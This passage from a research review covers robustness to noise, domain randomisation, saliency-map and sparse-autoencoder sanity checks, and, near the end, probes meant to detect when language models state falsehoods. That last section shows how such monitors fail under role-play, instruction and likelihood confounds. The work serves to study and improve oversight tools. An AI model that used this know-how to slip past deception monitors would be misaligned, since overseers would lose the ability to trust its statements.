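Patch Gaussian and AugMix scored equally well on ImageNet-C. On corruptions dissimilar to those in ImageNet-C, Patch Gaussian lost nearly all of its advantage, while AugMix kept more than half. High scores on ImageNet-C may therefore come partly from training on distortions that resemble the test's. This concern still applies because the top models on a public ranking of corruption robustness rely entirely on rule-based distortions, according to *Stylized Synthetic Augmentation further improves Corruption Robustness* (2025).

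The same experiments give a reason to train on many kinds of noise. When Mintun and colleagues trained networks on a mixture of impulse noise (a colour version of salt-and-pepper noise) and motion blur, error on impulse noise stayed low until almost none of the training pictures contained it. A few examples similar to the noise a model will face can be enough, so developers can cover many kinds without giving up much practice on any one.

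### Simulated and real damage

All of these tests used simulated damage. Taori and colleagues found that robustness to simulated damage was at best a weak predictor of robustness to natural changes in the data. But *The Many Faces of Robustness* (2020) reports that every method that had helped on ImageNet-C also helped on real blurry photographs. The photographs came from Flickr. *Towards Robustness of Neural Networks* (2021) reports that the researchers found 1,000 of them by searching for class names together with the word "blurry".

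Mintun and colleagues suggest that the similarity between simulated and real changes explains the conflict. Real blur looks like simulated blur, whereas Taori and colleagues used new photograph collections, unusual scenes and successive video frames, which differ from ImageNet in many ways besides blur or grain. *Using Synthetic Corruptions to Measure Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts* (2021) supports this explanation, since some selections of simulated corruptions predicted natural robustness much better than others. But Mintun and colleagues did not test models on images with real damage.

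### Speech in noise

Furnon, Serizel and colleagues (2020) compared artificial and real noise more directly in *DNN-based mask estimation for distributed speech enhancement in spatially unconstrained microphone arrays*. They trained three copies of a network to separate speech from noise in simulated rooms. One copy was trained on speech-shaped noise, a steady artificial sound that overlaps with the frequencies of speech. Another was trained on recordings of everyday noises, and the third on half of each. The copies trained on one kind of noise did best on that kind, and the copy trained on both did at least as well as each of them. Artificial noise alone was therefore a poor substitute for recordings, but training on recordings alone also left the network weaker on some noises, particularly steady ones.

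Results from 2026 suggest that the benefit of training on artificial noise depends on a model's earlier training. *Mind the Gap* (2026) tested training with added noise and echo on two systems for conversations with several speakers. For a recogniser built on Whisper, a speech model trained on a very large and varied collection of recordings, training with added noise reduced the average error only from 14.0% to 13.7%. For Sortformer, which identifies who is speaking when, adding both noise and echo reduced it from 26.1% to 22.2%. Despite their broad training, Whisper and similar models are still sensitive to unfamiliar noise, according to *NOPE-HYPE* (2026).

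Artificial acoustics can also make synthetic speech more useful for training. In *How to Leverage Synthetic Speech for LLM-Based ASR Systems?* (2026), a recogniser trained on real speech got 8.68% of words wrong on a real test set. Adding an equal amount of synthetic speech barely changed the error rate (8.74%), but adding simulated room echo to that speech lowered it to 8.01%. *An Eight-Layer Framework for Synthetic ATC Speech Generation* (2026) reports a similar result for air traffic control. With the same 288 transcripts, synthetic voices with radio filtering and cockpit noise were more useful than clean ones. Perhaps the recogniser had relied on the unnatural regularity of the clean voices, and the added noise made that cue less reliable.

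### Domain randomisation

Robot developers apply the same idea to whole environments. Simulated practice is cheap and safe, but simulators get friction, lighting and camera images slightly wrong. Domain randomisation varies these properties at random during training, so that the real world is just one more variation. Jin, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Grounding Sim-to-Real Generalization in Robotic Manipulation*, write the objective as

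minimise E over ξ of E over x given ξ of loss(f(x), y)

where ξ is a setting of the simulator, x is what the robot observes under that setting, f is the model that controls it and y is the correct action. The simulator doesn't have to match reality, but its range of settings should include it.

The best-known early success dates from 2017. *What Transfers in Robot Learning?* (He and Xu, 2026) describes how Tobin and colleagues trained an object detector only on simulated images with random textures, lighting and camera positions. The detector located real objects to within about 1.5 cm, accurately enough for a robot to grasp them. But random variation can't make up for a simulator that leaves out something important. In 2018, another group found that varying the simulated physics was not enough to transfer walking to a real four-legged robot, and that they first had to model its motors more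 accurately.

The most useful variation to train on depends on what will change when the model is used. In more than 10,000 trials on real robots, Jin and colleagues found that varying the table height and camera position in training helped more than varying textures or lighting. *VLK* (2026) found that varying the lighting helped a walking humanoid more than varying the camera, in simulated tests where both changed. The robot succeeded in 41% of tests when trained without randomisation, 48% with random cameras and 87% with random lighting.

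A wider range isn't always better. In *AffordSim* (2026), a robot had to put a banana on a plate, with the objects placed anywhere within a 10 cm range. Pi 0.5, a general-purpose robot model, succeeded once in ten attempts after training with fixed positions, three times after training with a 10 cm range, five times with 20 cm and four times with 30 cm. These counts are too small to show that 20 cm is better than 30 cm, and the wider ranges also came with more demonstrations. Independent replications are scarce in this field, and He and Xu found none in their collection of robot-learning studies.

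Researchers still use simple noise. For example, *Humanoid SRL* (2026) adds Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.035 radians, or about 2 degrees, to a simulated robot's joint readings.

### Wrong labels

Label noise changes the recorded answer instead of the input. In the linear model, adding random noise η to y raises the average squared error by the variance of η, provided η averages zero and is unrelated to the inputs. This increase doesn't depend on the weights, so the noise doesn't change the best model given unlimited data, but it makes estimates from limited data less precise. Systematic errors are worse because a model can learn them. If annotators often label wolves in snow as huskies, training rewards the model for making the same mistake.

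Strong input noise can also make a label wrong. Jaiswal (2023), in *Implicit Design Choices and Their Impact on Emotion Recognition Model Development*, distinguishes noise that changes the emotion people hear in a voice from noise that doesn't. If the noise changes the emotion people hear, the original label may no longer be correct, and training on it can teach the model the wrong answer.

Wrong labels in a test set can make the worse of two models score higher. Suppose 50 of 1,000 test pictures have wrong labels. Model A identifies 97% of all the pictures correctly and never gives one of the wrong labels, so it scores about 92.2%. Model B identifies only 95% of the correctly labelled pictures, but it has learned the annotators' mistakes and gives the recorded wrong label on 30 of the 50 mislabelled ones, so it scores about 93.3%.

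Extra label errors in a new test set can also look like a failure to generalise. Taori and colleagues therefore used natural test sets whose labels people had carefully reviewed. They acknowledge that the labels in one of these sets, ObjectNet, may be flawed, but cite a reanalysis in which accuracy still dropped substantially after allowing for this.

### A decisive test

A fair test would train separate copies of a model on clean data, data with artificial noise and data with real noise, then compare them on types of real noise that were absent from all their training data. *Denoising GER* (2025) describes a speech collection, CHiME-4, that provides some of the necessary data. It contains real recordings from a bus, a café, a pedestrian area and a street junction, as well as clean speech mixed with background noise from the same four places. Training one copy on the mixtures and another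 on the recordings would show how much performance is lost by simulating noise of the same type. Testing general robustness would also require holding back whole types of noise from training, as *StableToken* (2025) does with ten of the 50 sound categories in a public collection.

Researchers should also measure how closely each practice noise resembles each test noise before seeing the results. If practice helps only with similar noise, its benefit should shrink towards zero as the resemblance decreases. If practice gives general robustness, some benefit should remain even for real noise unlike anything in training.

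## Can explanation methods reveal an artefact nobody suspected?

Developers who add noise during training have to guess what kind of noise a model will encounter. Explanation methods seem to need no such guess, because they are meant to show which features a trained model uses. The best evidence for this is the unsuspected copyright tag that Lapuschkin and colleagues found on the horse pictures. But developers can't learn from a few successes how often these methods miss an artefact or flag one that the model ignores.

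Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, point out that explanations have often exposed shortcuts that researchers already knew about or suspected. They describe a harder case, in which an engineer receives a finished model for detecting knee arthritis and does not suspect that it relies on a hospital tag in the X-rays. In user studies, people have often failed to find such faults.

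### Randomising the weights or the labels

An attribution map can't help the engineer unless it depends on the model. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) proposed two tests of this. In the first, they replaced a trained network's weights with random ones, starting at the output and working back layer by layer, and compared each new map with the original. In the second, they shuffled the training labels and trained a network until it had memorised more than 95% of them. Such a network can only guess on new images, so its maps should differ from those of a network that learned the real labels.

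Plain gradients passed both tests, as did GradCAM, which uses gradients at the last convolutional layer to mark broad regions of a picture. Guided backpropagation, which discards negative gradients on the way back through the network, failed, as did its combination with GradCAM. Their maps hardly changed even when all the weights were random. They looked much like the output of an edge detector, a filter that marks sharp changes in brightness without a trained model. An edge detector outlines the bird in a photograph, so a person may take its output for a good explanation.

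Integrated gradients gave a mixed result because the method multiplies gradients by the input's difference from a baseline. Suppose a row of pixels has the values 0, 0, 1, 1, 0 and the baseline is black (0). If a trained network's average gradients are 3, −2, 2, −1, 4, the attributions are 0, 0, 2, −1, 0. If a random network's are −1, 5, −2, 3, 1, the attributions are 0, 0, −2, 3, 0. Both maps mark the same two pixels, with opposite signs. In the experiment, the bird was still visible after the researchers randomised several blocks of layers, but the rank correlation between the signed maps fell to zero almost at once. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) reports that versions of the method without this multiplication gave almost random-looking maps for a network trained on shuffled labels.

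An explanation method that fails the tests by Adebayo and colleagues is unsuitable for finding faults in a model. Passing them proves much less, because a method's map can change when the model changes and still mark the wrong part of the picture. Adebayo and colleagues called the tests a stepping stone to stricter evaluation, not a verdict on existing methods.

### Objections to the randomisation tests

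The result of comparing a trained network's saliency map with a random network's can depend on the task. Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, point out that an MNIST image contains only a digit. A good map for a trained network should mark the digit, but a random network may also respond mainly to the digit, so the two maps can look alike even if the method works.

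Yona and Greenfeld therefore designed tasks in which the correct map for the trained network would differ from the map for a random one. In one task, they deleted the bottom half of some digits, and the network had to tell whether a digit was complete. In another, each picture combined two photographs, such as an espresso and a baboon, and only the espresso determined the label. Guided backpropagation now passed the test, because its maps marked the espresso for the trained network and both objects for the random one. They accept that a useful map must depend on the model, but they conclude that the test may be too weak to separate good methods from bad ones.

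In *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022) object to how the weight test measures change. The test often uses the structural similarity index (SSIM), which is 1 for identical pictures and close to 0 for two unrelated patterns of noise. A useless tool that drew new random dots each time would therefore get an almost perfect score on the test. Gradient maps are noisy, which may partly explain why they did so well.

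They also argue that an accurate map should sometimes change little when layers are randomised. Randomising the layers near the output leaves the earlier layers intact, and strong signals from those layers tend to dominate whatever follows. If one group of signals is at least ten times as strong as another group of the same size, then by their theorem the weaker group has only about a 3% chance of contributing more to a neuron with random weights. Many networks also have skip connections, which carry signals past a layer unchanged. In one such network, the scores for the 1,000 classes after a layer was randomised were still clearly correlated with the original scores.

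The researchers blurred the parts of a picture that each map marked as most important. Guided backpropagation and several versions of relevance propagation predicted the resulting drop in the model's score better than gradients did, which reverses the weight test's ranking. Some of these researchers had helped to develop relevance propagation, but their point about noise holds anyway. They recommend using the weight test only to check whether a map responds to the model at all, not to rank the methods that pass.

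Two revised tests come from Hedström, Weber and colleagues (2024), in *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. The first averages the maps over 50 slightly noisy copies of each picture before comparing them, and it randomises the layers nearest the input first. The averaging reduced the largest difference between methods from 0.38 to 0.34 on one network and from 0.50 to 0.46 on another, so noise accounted for only a small part of it. The second test avoids similarity scores. It measures how much the entropy of the map's values, ξ, rises once all the weights are random:

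(ξ(random) − ξ(trained)) / ξ(trained)

A positive result means that the map has become more disordered, as expected if it had reflected what the network learned. The older version is still used. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) applies the weight test and compares absolute values, which discards the signs that mattered so much for integrated gradients.

### Models that rely on a planted artefact

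Adebayo and colleagues tested whether a person could find a hospital tag, which none of these tests measures. They trained models with known faults on three tasks: estimating a child's stage of development from a hand X-ray, grading arthritis from a knee X-ray, and recognising ten breeds of dog. To create the faults, they altered the training pictures of one class by adding a text tag, adding vertical stripes or blurring the background.

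They confirmed that a model relied on the artefact with a spurious score:

score = P(model predicts class j after adding the artefact | it did not predict j before)

Here j is the class that had the artefact in training. Suppose a model assigns 200 untagged hand X-rays to classes other than "pre-puberty". If adding the tag changes 180 of those predictions to "pre-puberty", the score is 0.9. The researchers called a model spurious if its score was above 0.85, and normal if it was below 0.1 for every class and all three artefacts. A model that relies partly on an artefact can fall between these thresholds, so the study covers the clearest cases, which should be the easiest to detect.

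For attribution maps, they used SSIM in three measures:

- **Known artefact:** how closely a spurious model's map of a picture with the artefact matches an ideal map that marks only the artefact. Higher is better.
- **Unknown artefact:** how similar the spurious and normal models' maps are for pictures without the artefact. If they are very similar, the map gives no warning, so lower is better.
- **False alarm:** how similar the two models' maps are for pictures with the artefact. If they are very similar, a normal model looks as if it were spurious, so lower is better.

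The researchers treat values of 0.2–0.4 as weak similarity, 0.5–0.7 as moderate and above 0.75 as high. For the hand X-rays, the results were:

| Method | Known: tag | Known: blur | Unknown: tag | Unknown: blur | False alarm: tag | False alarm: blur |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.65 | 0.21 | 0.37 | 0.28 | 0.51 | 0.48 |
| SmoothGrad (gradients averaged over noisy copies) | 0.66 | 0.20 | 0.39 | 0.29 | 0.55 | 0.49 |
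| Integrated gradients | 0.67 | 0.19 | 0.35 | 0.24 | 0.53 | 0.47 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.81 | 0.13 | 0.75 | 0.64 | 0.68 | 0.51 |

All four methods marked a known tag fairly well, but none reliably marked the blurred background. Guided backpropagation marked the tag best but was also the most prone to false alarms. That fits its failure in 2018, since a method that mostly marks edges will outline a tag whether or not the model uses it.

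The researchers also compared the normal models' maps with the ideal map of the artefact. For gradients on the dog pictures, the similarity was 0.76 for the normal models and 0.71 for the spurious models. These gradient maps therefore marked the tag at least as clearly in models that did not use it as in models that did.

Adebayo and colleagues conclude that the maps don't reveal an unknown artefact. Their similarity measure clearly supports this only for guided backpropagation. For the other methods, similarities were 0.35–0.39, so the two models' maps differed considerably. This may be only because any two separately trained networks give somewhat different maps. Comparing pairs of normal models would have shown how much difference to expect.

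The measure also assumes that the engineer sees only pictures without the artefact, but someone with access to the training data may also see pictures with it. If a fifth of the pictures in a class have a tag, as with the horses, a random sample of ten has an 89% chance (1 − 0.8¹⁰) of including at least one tagged picture. The main danger then is a false alarm, because the map may mark the tag for a normal model too.

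### Concepts and influential examples

When the researchers tested for each artefact by name, concept activation vectors detected reliance on the tag and the stripes, with few false alarms, but not on the blur. When the researchers tested only medical concepts, such as the wrist and the finger joints, the scores did not differ significantly between spurious and normal models.

The ACE method finds its own concepts by cutting pictures into segments, so it could in principle detect an artefact that nobody has named. But its segmentation step isolated the tag in only 25% of the pictures tested and did not work for the stripes or the blur.

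Ranking training examples by influence put more pictures with the artefact near the top for spurious models, provided the picture being explained also contained it. This can help, but it can also mislead, because a common check on such rankings is whether the top examples belong to the same class as the picture being explained. Spurious models did better on this check because all the training pictures with the artefact came from one class.

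### The blinded study

The researchers then asked 200 people to judge a dog-breed model with the help of an explanation. About half had trained a machine learning model before. They told one randomly chosen group about possible artefacts and did not tell the other. Participants rated how likely they were to recommend the model, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). The median ratings were:

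| Explanation | Normal model, not warned | Normal model, warned | Spurious model, not warned | Spurious model, warned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Concept activation vectors | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential examples | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| None | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |

Only people who had been warned and saw concept scores rejected the spurious model. Unwarned people who saw either SmoothGrad or concept scores gave the spurious model a median rating one point lower than the normal one. This could be a faint sign that they detected the artefact, but the warned group without explanations rated the spurious model one point higher than the normal one, so differences of this size may be chance.

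*Sparks of Explainability* (2025) describes human studies in which people who saw uninformative explanations, included as a control, were worse at predicting a classifier's decisions than people who saw none. This result ruled out the possibility that any explanation helps simply by making people pay more attention.

### Explainer Divergence Scores

In *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022) reply that the three measures are hard to interpret. They invented an ideal attribution method that always marks the artefact when a model relies on it, and a useless one that produces only noise. On the measure for known artefacts, the ideal method scored 1.000 and the useless one scored 0.965. The measures also use different units for maps, concepts and influential examples, so they can't be used to compare which type of explanation works best.

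Their alternative replaces the human user with a classifier. For each artefact, they trained 100 spurious and 100 normal models. They then trained the classifier on explanations from 70 models of each kind, labelled "spurious" or "normal", and tested it on explanations from the other 60 models. Its test accuracy is the Explainer Divergence Score. Guessing would score 50%. The noise method scored 51.2% and the ideal method 82.3%.

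They tested real methods on two collections of computer-generated shapes, with a small square, a stripe or random noise as the artefact:

| Pictures and artefact | Integrated gradients | Influential examples | Concepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flat shapes, square | 79.9% | 88.7% | 71.5% |
| Flat shapes, stripe | 83.1% | 88.1% | 70.7% |
| Flat shapes, noise | 71.7% | 79.5% | 74.4% |
| 3D shapes, square | 100% | 67.5% | 59.5% |
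| 3D shapes, stripe | 99.6% | 86.7% | 72.0% |
| 3D shapes, noise | 98.7% | 70.3% | 56.9% |

Explanations can therefore contain information about a fault even when people would miss it. When 3D shapes lacked the artefact and belonged to other classes, Cardozo and colleagues could see no obvious sign of it in the shapes' maps, yet the classifier was at least 98% accurate on those maps.

But the classifier had trained on labelled explanations of 70 models with the same fault, so this was not a test of finding an unknown artefact. The engineer with the knee model has no such examples. It is also unclear what the classifier detected to reach its near-perfect scores. Even the ideal method scored only 49.2% on pictures of other classes without the artefact, because a map that marks only what the model uses cannot reveal the fault in those pictures. The spurious and normal models had trained on different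 data, which may have caused other differences in the maps. Testing this would require models that trained on data with the artefact but did not learn to use it.

### Tests from 2025 and 2026

Bolaños, Ferrer and Fuentes (2026), in *Uncovering shortcut learning in audio classifiers by discovering recurring concepts*, chose five pairs of sounds that occur together in real recordings, such as applause and laughter. For each pair, they trained one classifier on clips where the second sound always accompanied the first, and a clean classifier on clips without the second sound.

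One method doesn't need anyone to name a suspected sound beforehand. It silences short stretches of a clip to find those that most affect the classifier's answer. Six audio-language models then describe the sounds in these stretches, and a language model extracts the concepts that recur across 30 clips. The method keeps a concept if at least three of the six audio-language models agree on it.

To find out which classifiers had learned a shortcut, the researchers tested them with and without the second sound:

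| Target and accompanying sound | Recall with it | Recall without it | Accompanying concept found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applause and laughter | 94.3% | 86.8% | Laughter |
| Car and male speech | 89.7% | 76.7% | Male speech |
| Liquid and female speech | 84.7% | 57.9% | Speaking |
| Bird and wind | 88.9% | 71.3% | Continuous sound |
| Dog and clock | 79.1% | 79.7% | None |

Recall here is the average of recall on the target sound and recall on all other sounds. Four classifiers had learned the shortcut, and the method clearly named three of the four accompanying sounds. One of the six audio-language models named the wind, but the method discarded that answer because three models had to agree. The dog classifier had not learned to use the clock, and the method correctly did not mention clocks.

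This is the most encouraging of the recent results, but the sample is tiny and the control for false alarms is weak. The method never listed laughter for the clean applause classifier, but the clips used in that test contained no laughter. A stricter control would be to run the method on the clean classifier's answers for clips with laughter. The scoring also ignored extra concepts. For the clean applause classifier, the method listed "beep" and "explosion", and an investigator who didn't know what the researchers had planted might have suspected either.

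For text, Ravuru and Srivastava let a language model propose the cues, so no person has to suspect them first. But the cues the model found on MultiNLI, such as negation and word overlap, were already well known, and its training data may have included descriptions of them. A planted cue that appears in no publication would be a better test.

Other recent work starts from a known feature. In *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025), researchers added a coloured patch to some training pictures of dogs, then applied their method to pictures of ships with the same patch. *Discovery and Spatial Characterisation of Multiple Shortcut Groups* (2026) studies where shortcuts appear in a picture, using sensitive attributes the researchers already know.

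### What a decisive test needs

In a decisive test, one team would plant the artefacts and a second team would look for them without knowing what they are or which models have them. The first team should include artefacts that are hard to see, such as a blurred background, because methods that find tags may miss them. It should also supply clean models and models that were trained on data containing the artefact but don't use it. Some investigators should work without explanation methods, since a person may notice a tag just by looking through the pictures.

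The investigators should have to name the artefact, not just call a model suspicious. The first team should count every wrong answer. False alarms matter because most models an engineer checks may be sound. Suppose 10 of 100 models rely on an artefact, and a method flags 80% of those and 30% of the rest. It flags 8 faulty models and 27 sound ones, so fewer than a quarter of its warnings are correct.

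The test also needs many models. Even if a method raised no false alarms on five clean models, its actual false-alarm rate could be as high as 45% (at 95% confidence, since 0.55⁵ is about 0.05). Lowering that limit to 5% would take 59 clean models without a false alarm.

When an explanation method is used only to suggest what to test next, the share of planted artefacts it finds matters more than the number of false alarms. An engineer can check a false alarm by adding the named feature to other pictures and calculating the spurious score, but has nothing to check when the method misses an artefact.

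## Do tools for reading language models pass the same checks?

Attribution maps show which part of an input mattered. Researchers who study language models often want to know other things, such as whether a model's internal state marks its own statement as false. For this they mostly use linear probes and sparse autoencoders, which read a model's activations, the lists of numbers that each layer passes to the next. Both tools are trained on data, so they can learn shortcuts of their own.

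### How a linear probe learns

To build a lie detector, a researcher runs a language model on statements labelled true or false and records the activations at one layer. A simple classifier, usually logistic regression, then learns a weight for each number:

P(true) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w·a + b)))

Here a is the list of activations, w the list of weights and b a constant. The language model itself doesn't change.

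A probe's high accuracy shows that the activations contain something that correlates with the label, but it may not be truth. Suppose they contain two signals. The first, t, is +1 for a true answer and −1 for a false one. The second, c, is +1 for an answer that follows the instructions and −1 for one that breaks them, and it is twice as strong, so the activations are (t, 2c). If every true answer in training follows the instructions and every false one breaks them, t always equals c. The smallest weights that give every training example a margin of 1 are 0.2 and 0.4, so the probe's score is 0.2t + 0.8c. This probe makes no mistakes in training, but it gives a true answer that breaks the instructions a score of −0.6 and so labels it false. Puli and colleagues found the same reliance on the stronger signal in their linear task.

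### How a sparse autoencoder learns

A sparse autoencoder needs no labels. It rebuilds each list of activations, x, from a large set of learned directions, d₁ to dₘ, using only a few at a time:

x̂ = z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + zₘdₘ

The numbers z₁ to zₘ are the features, and most of them are zero for any given word. Training minimises

‖x − x̂‖² + λ(|z₁| + |z₂| + … + |zₘ|)

where the first term is the error of the reconstruction and λ sets the penalty for using many features. Some designs instead fix how many features may be active. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, explain the reasoning: a whole collection of texts covers very many concepts, but a single sentence contains only a few, so a sparse description may pick out individual concepts.

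People can't label every feature because there are usually tens of thousands of them, so a language model reads texts that activate a feature and describes what they have in common. A second model uses the description to predict which other texts activate the feature. The accuracy of these predictions is the feature's interpretability score.

This training doesn't depend on how the language model uses a feature, so a feature may only reflect which words occur together. Suppose "doctor" and "male" each have a direction of length 1, at right angles, and the two concepts always appear together in the training texts. Two features, each with value 1, incur a penalty of 2λ. One feature for the pair rebuilds the same activations with a penalty of 1.41λ, so training favours the merged feature, even if the language model can treat the two concepts separately.

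### Autoencoders on untrained networks

One check, which guided backpropagation failed, compares a tool's output on a trained network with its output on a random one. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, applied it to autoencoders for Pythia, a family of open language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They trained some autoencoders on the finished models and others on versions with random weights. As a control, they also fed a finished model random numbers in place of words, drawing new numbers each time a word occurred.

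On the largest model, interpretability scores for the trained and random versions overlapped, while the control scored close to chance. In the smallest models, random versions scored lower than trained ones. The control's low score suggests that random networks score well because they give the same word similar activations each time, and a feature that responds to one word is easy to describe.

Heap and colleagues did find a measure that separated trained models from random ones. They used entropy to measure how widely each feature's activity spread over different words. In trained models this spread grew in later layers, as expected if features become more abstract, while in random models the features stayed tied to one or a few words.

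The high scores may be accurate, because an autoencoder could be correctly describing the little that a random network does. Yona and Greenfeld raised a similar objection about attribution maps of digits. Even so, a high score cannot show that a feature comes from something the model learned.

*Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) reports high scores for a random version of GPT-2, another language model. The random model's features did not recur when the researchers retrained the autoencoder with a different seed, so recurrence may be a useful second check. This check is demanding, since Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, cites an earlier finding that only about 30% of features recur across seeds.

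### Autoencoders with random parts

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, kept the language model intact and instead randomised part of the autoencoder, then trained the rest. They tested three versions. The first fixed the directions at random values, and the second let training move them only a limited distance from a random start. The third fixed the weights that determine which inputs activate each feature.

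They compared these with fully trained autoencoders on several tests. Explained variance is the share of the variation in the activations that the reconstruction captures. The probing test looks for the one feature that best identifies a concept, such as a profession, and measures its accuracy, where guessing gives 0.5. The editing test changes features to make the model place Paris in Japan, for example, while it continues to say that people in Paris speak French. For one common design, on a middle layer of the model Gemma-2-2B, the averages over three runs were:

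| Autoencoder | Explained variance | Probing | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Directions kept near a random start | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Directions fixed at random | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Activating weights fixed at random | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

In Korznikov and colleagues' summary, the random versions scored 0.87 on interpretability, compared with 0.90 for full training. On probing the scores were 0.69 and 0.72, and on editing they were 0.73 and 0.72. But the probing and editing scores come from different random versions, and no single random version in the table matches full training on every measure. Across two designs and three model layers, full training was significantly better in all 30 comparisons of explained variance, 21 of 30 on probing and 20 of 30 on editing.

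The random versions are also only partly random. In the second version, each direction had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting point (1 means the same direction and 0 a right angle). A direction can meet this limit and still have a similarity of 0.6 with something meaningful, if it combines 0.8 times the random start with 0.6 times a learned direction at right angles to it. When Korznikov and colleagues raised the limit to 0.95, which reduces the largest possible learned part to 0.31, probing fell from 0.66 to 0.64 and editing from 0.73 to 0.68. Most of the performance on these two tests therefore didn't depend on the looser limit.

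The interpretability score also depends only on when each feature is active, which the autoencoder can still learn when the directions are fixed. When the researchers fixed the activating weights instead, only about 30% of features scored above 0.7.

### Weak tests or meaningless features?

If a partly random autoencoder scores nearly as well as a trained one on a test, a good score on that test doesn't show that the trained features are real. The features may still be meaningful, because the test may be too easy to distinguish good features from bad ones, just as well-prepared and badly prepared students can get almost the same marks on an easy exam. Korznikov and colleagues also describe their results as a criticism of the evaluation methods, not of autoencoders themselves.

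Chanin's audit of SAEBench, the standard set of tests, supports the view that the tests are weak. One of them, spurious correlation removal, starts with a probe trained on biased data, such as texts in which all doctors are men. It then measures how much of the bias disappears when researchers switch off the features linked to gender. On artificial data, Chanin built a perfect autoencoder from the known features, and the test ranked it below 11 of 35 trained ones. On real activations, with 500 features switched off, scores fell as training continued.

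Probing agreed best with the known features, but the standard version is noisy. Chanin found that the scores of two single runs with one feature must differ by about 0.035 before the difference is reliable, which is more than the gap between 0.69 and 0.72. A version with 113 datasets instead of five lowers that threshold to 0.004, so it could detect much smaller advantages of full training.

To judge the features themselves, researchers need data whose true features are known. Korznikov and colleagues made artificial activations from 3,200 known directions in a space of 100 dimensions, with about 20 active at a time. Some directions were much more common than others, as seems true of real models. Four autoencoder designs each explained about 71% of the variance, but three recovered only 7–9% of the directions, almost all common ones. The fourth, TopK, recovered 43%.

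When all 3,200 artificial directions were equally common, TopK recovered 99.9% of them, while another design recovered three. So these tools don't always fail, but on real activations, partly random versions of TopK still did almost as well as the trained one. The artificial directions were also independent, unlike most concepts in language.

Peng and colleagues offer the best defence of autoencoders, distinguishing between using them to act on known concepts and using them to discover unknown ones. Most negative results concern known concepts. In one evaluation with 113 tasks, for example, classifiers that used an autoencoder's features did no better than classifiers that used the activations directly. This is unsurprising, because a reconstruction can't contain more information than the original activations. But someone has to name a concept before training a direct classifier to detect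 it. An autoencoder can produce a list of candidate concepts, such as those that predict which headlines people click on, and Peng and colleagues suggest also using it to find unknown spurious correlations.

This defence holds despite the random-baseline results, because researchers can test each candidate by other means, such as editing the input. But it does not address missing features. If autoencoders mostly recover common directions, they may miss an artefact that appears in only a small share of the data, leaving it off the list of candidates to test.

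### Lie detectors and role-play

The more useful check for probes is to separate the intended property from whatever usually accompanies it. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2026) did this with 8,916 responses from Llama 3.3 70B, Gemma 3 27B and Gemma 4 31B. Each model answered 1,486 factual questions twice, once as an ordinary assistant and once in a role that contradicts the facts, such as a flat-earther or an astronomer who believes that the Sun circles the Earth. The researchers counted an answer as a lie if it contradicted what the model consistently said as an assistant, so a role-played falsehood counted as a lie even if nobody intended to deceive.

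The researchers tested eight earlier probes, one of them in two versions. Most seemed to work on Llama, with an AUC between 0.86 and 0.94 for ranking true answers above false ones. But the system prompt, the instruction that precedes the question, assigned a role for every false answer and for none of the true ones. A probe could therefore have scored perfectly by detecting the role. When they placed both answers after the same role prompt, several probes did much worse, and some fell below 0.5, meaning they usually ranked the false answer higher.

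Three further datasets each set truth against one possible companion:

- **Likelihood:** the model sees a quiz in which wrong answers earn points and most of the earlier answers are wrong. The false answer to the next question is then more probable than the true one.
- **Persona belief:** the system prompt describes a character, Nora, who privately believes that 7 × 6 is 13, but it leaves the answer open. The false answer agrees with Nora.
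- **Instruction compliance:** the prompt asks for a sum in square brackets. The true answer comes in round brackets and the false one in square brackets.

The table shows results on Llama for four of the earlier probes and for a new one that von Klinski and colleagues built:

| Training data of the probe | Same role prompt | Likelihood | Persona belief | Compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple true and false facts in a chat | 0.885 | 1.000 | 0.791 | 0.105 |
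| Facts after "be honest" or "be dishonest" | 0.438 | 0.399 | 0.747 | 0.170 |
| Replies to "Did you lie?" | 0.328 | 1.000 | 0.993 | 0.141 |
| True and false replies to the same prompt | 0.901 | 0.639 | 1.000 | 0.032 |
| New probe | 0.976 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

Every earlier probe failed at least one of the three tests on Llama. An AUC of 0.032 means that the probe almost always gave the higher score to the false answer that followed the instructions, as in the example with two signals. A probe that detected nothing would have an AUC of about 0.5.

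The new probe uses the same simple facts as the first one in the table. The main addition is that in a third of its training examples, the system prompt instructs the model to give a wrong answer. The researchers supply both the right and the wrong answer and label each only by whether it is true, so the true answer goes against the instruction and is also the less likely one. With this addition, AUC on the compliance test rose from 0.105 to 1.000.

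The probe's success on compliance and likelihood is partly a result of its training data, which the researchers designed to separate both from truth. The improvements on persona belief, from 0.791 to 1.000, and on the role-play answers are better evidence, since neither appeared in the training data. The probe's performance is still uneven, with an AUC of only 0.693 on Gemma 3 when the role was a wizard from the Harry Potter books.

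Passing all three tests isn't enough, either. On Gemma 4, the "Did you lie?" probe scored at least 0.99 on each of them but only 0.171 when both answers followed the same role prompt. The probe must have relied on some other feature that usually accompanies truth. The unfamiliar combination of prompt and answer probably doesn't cause such failures in general, because the same probe had an AUC of 0.991 on Llama when the researchers placed both answers after the ordinary assistant prompt.

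### Probes matched to a type of deception

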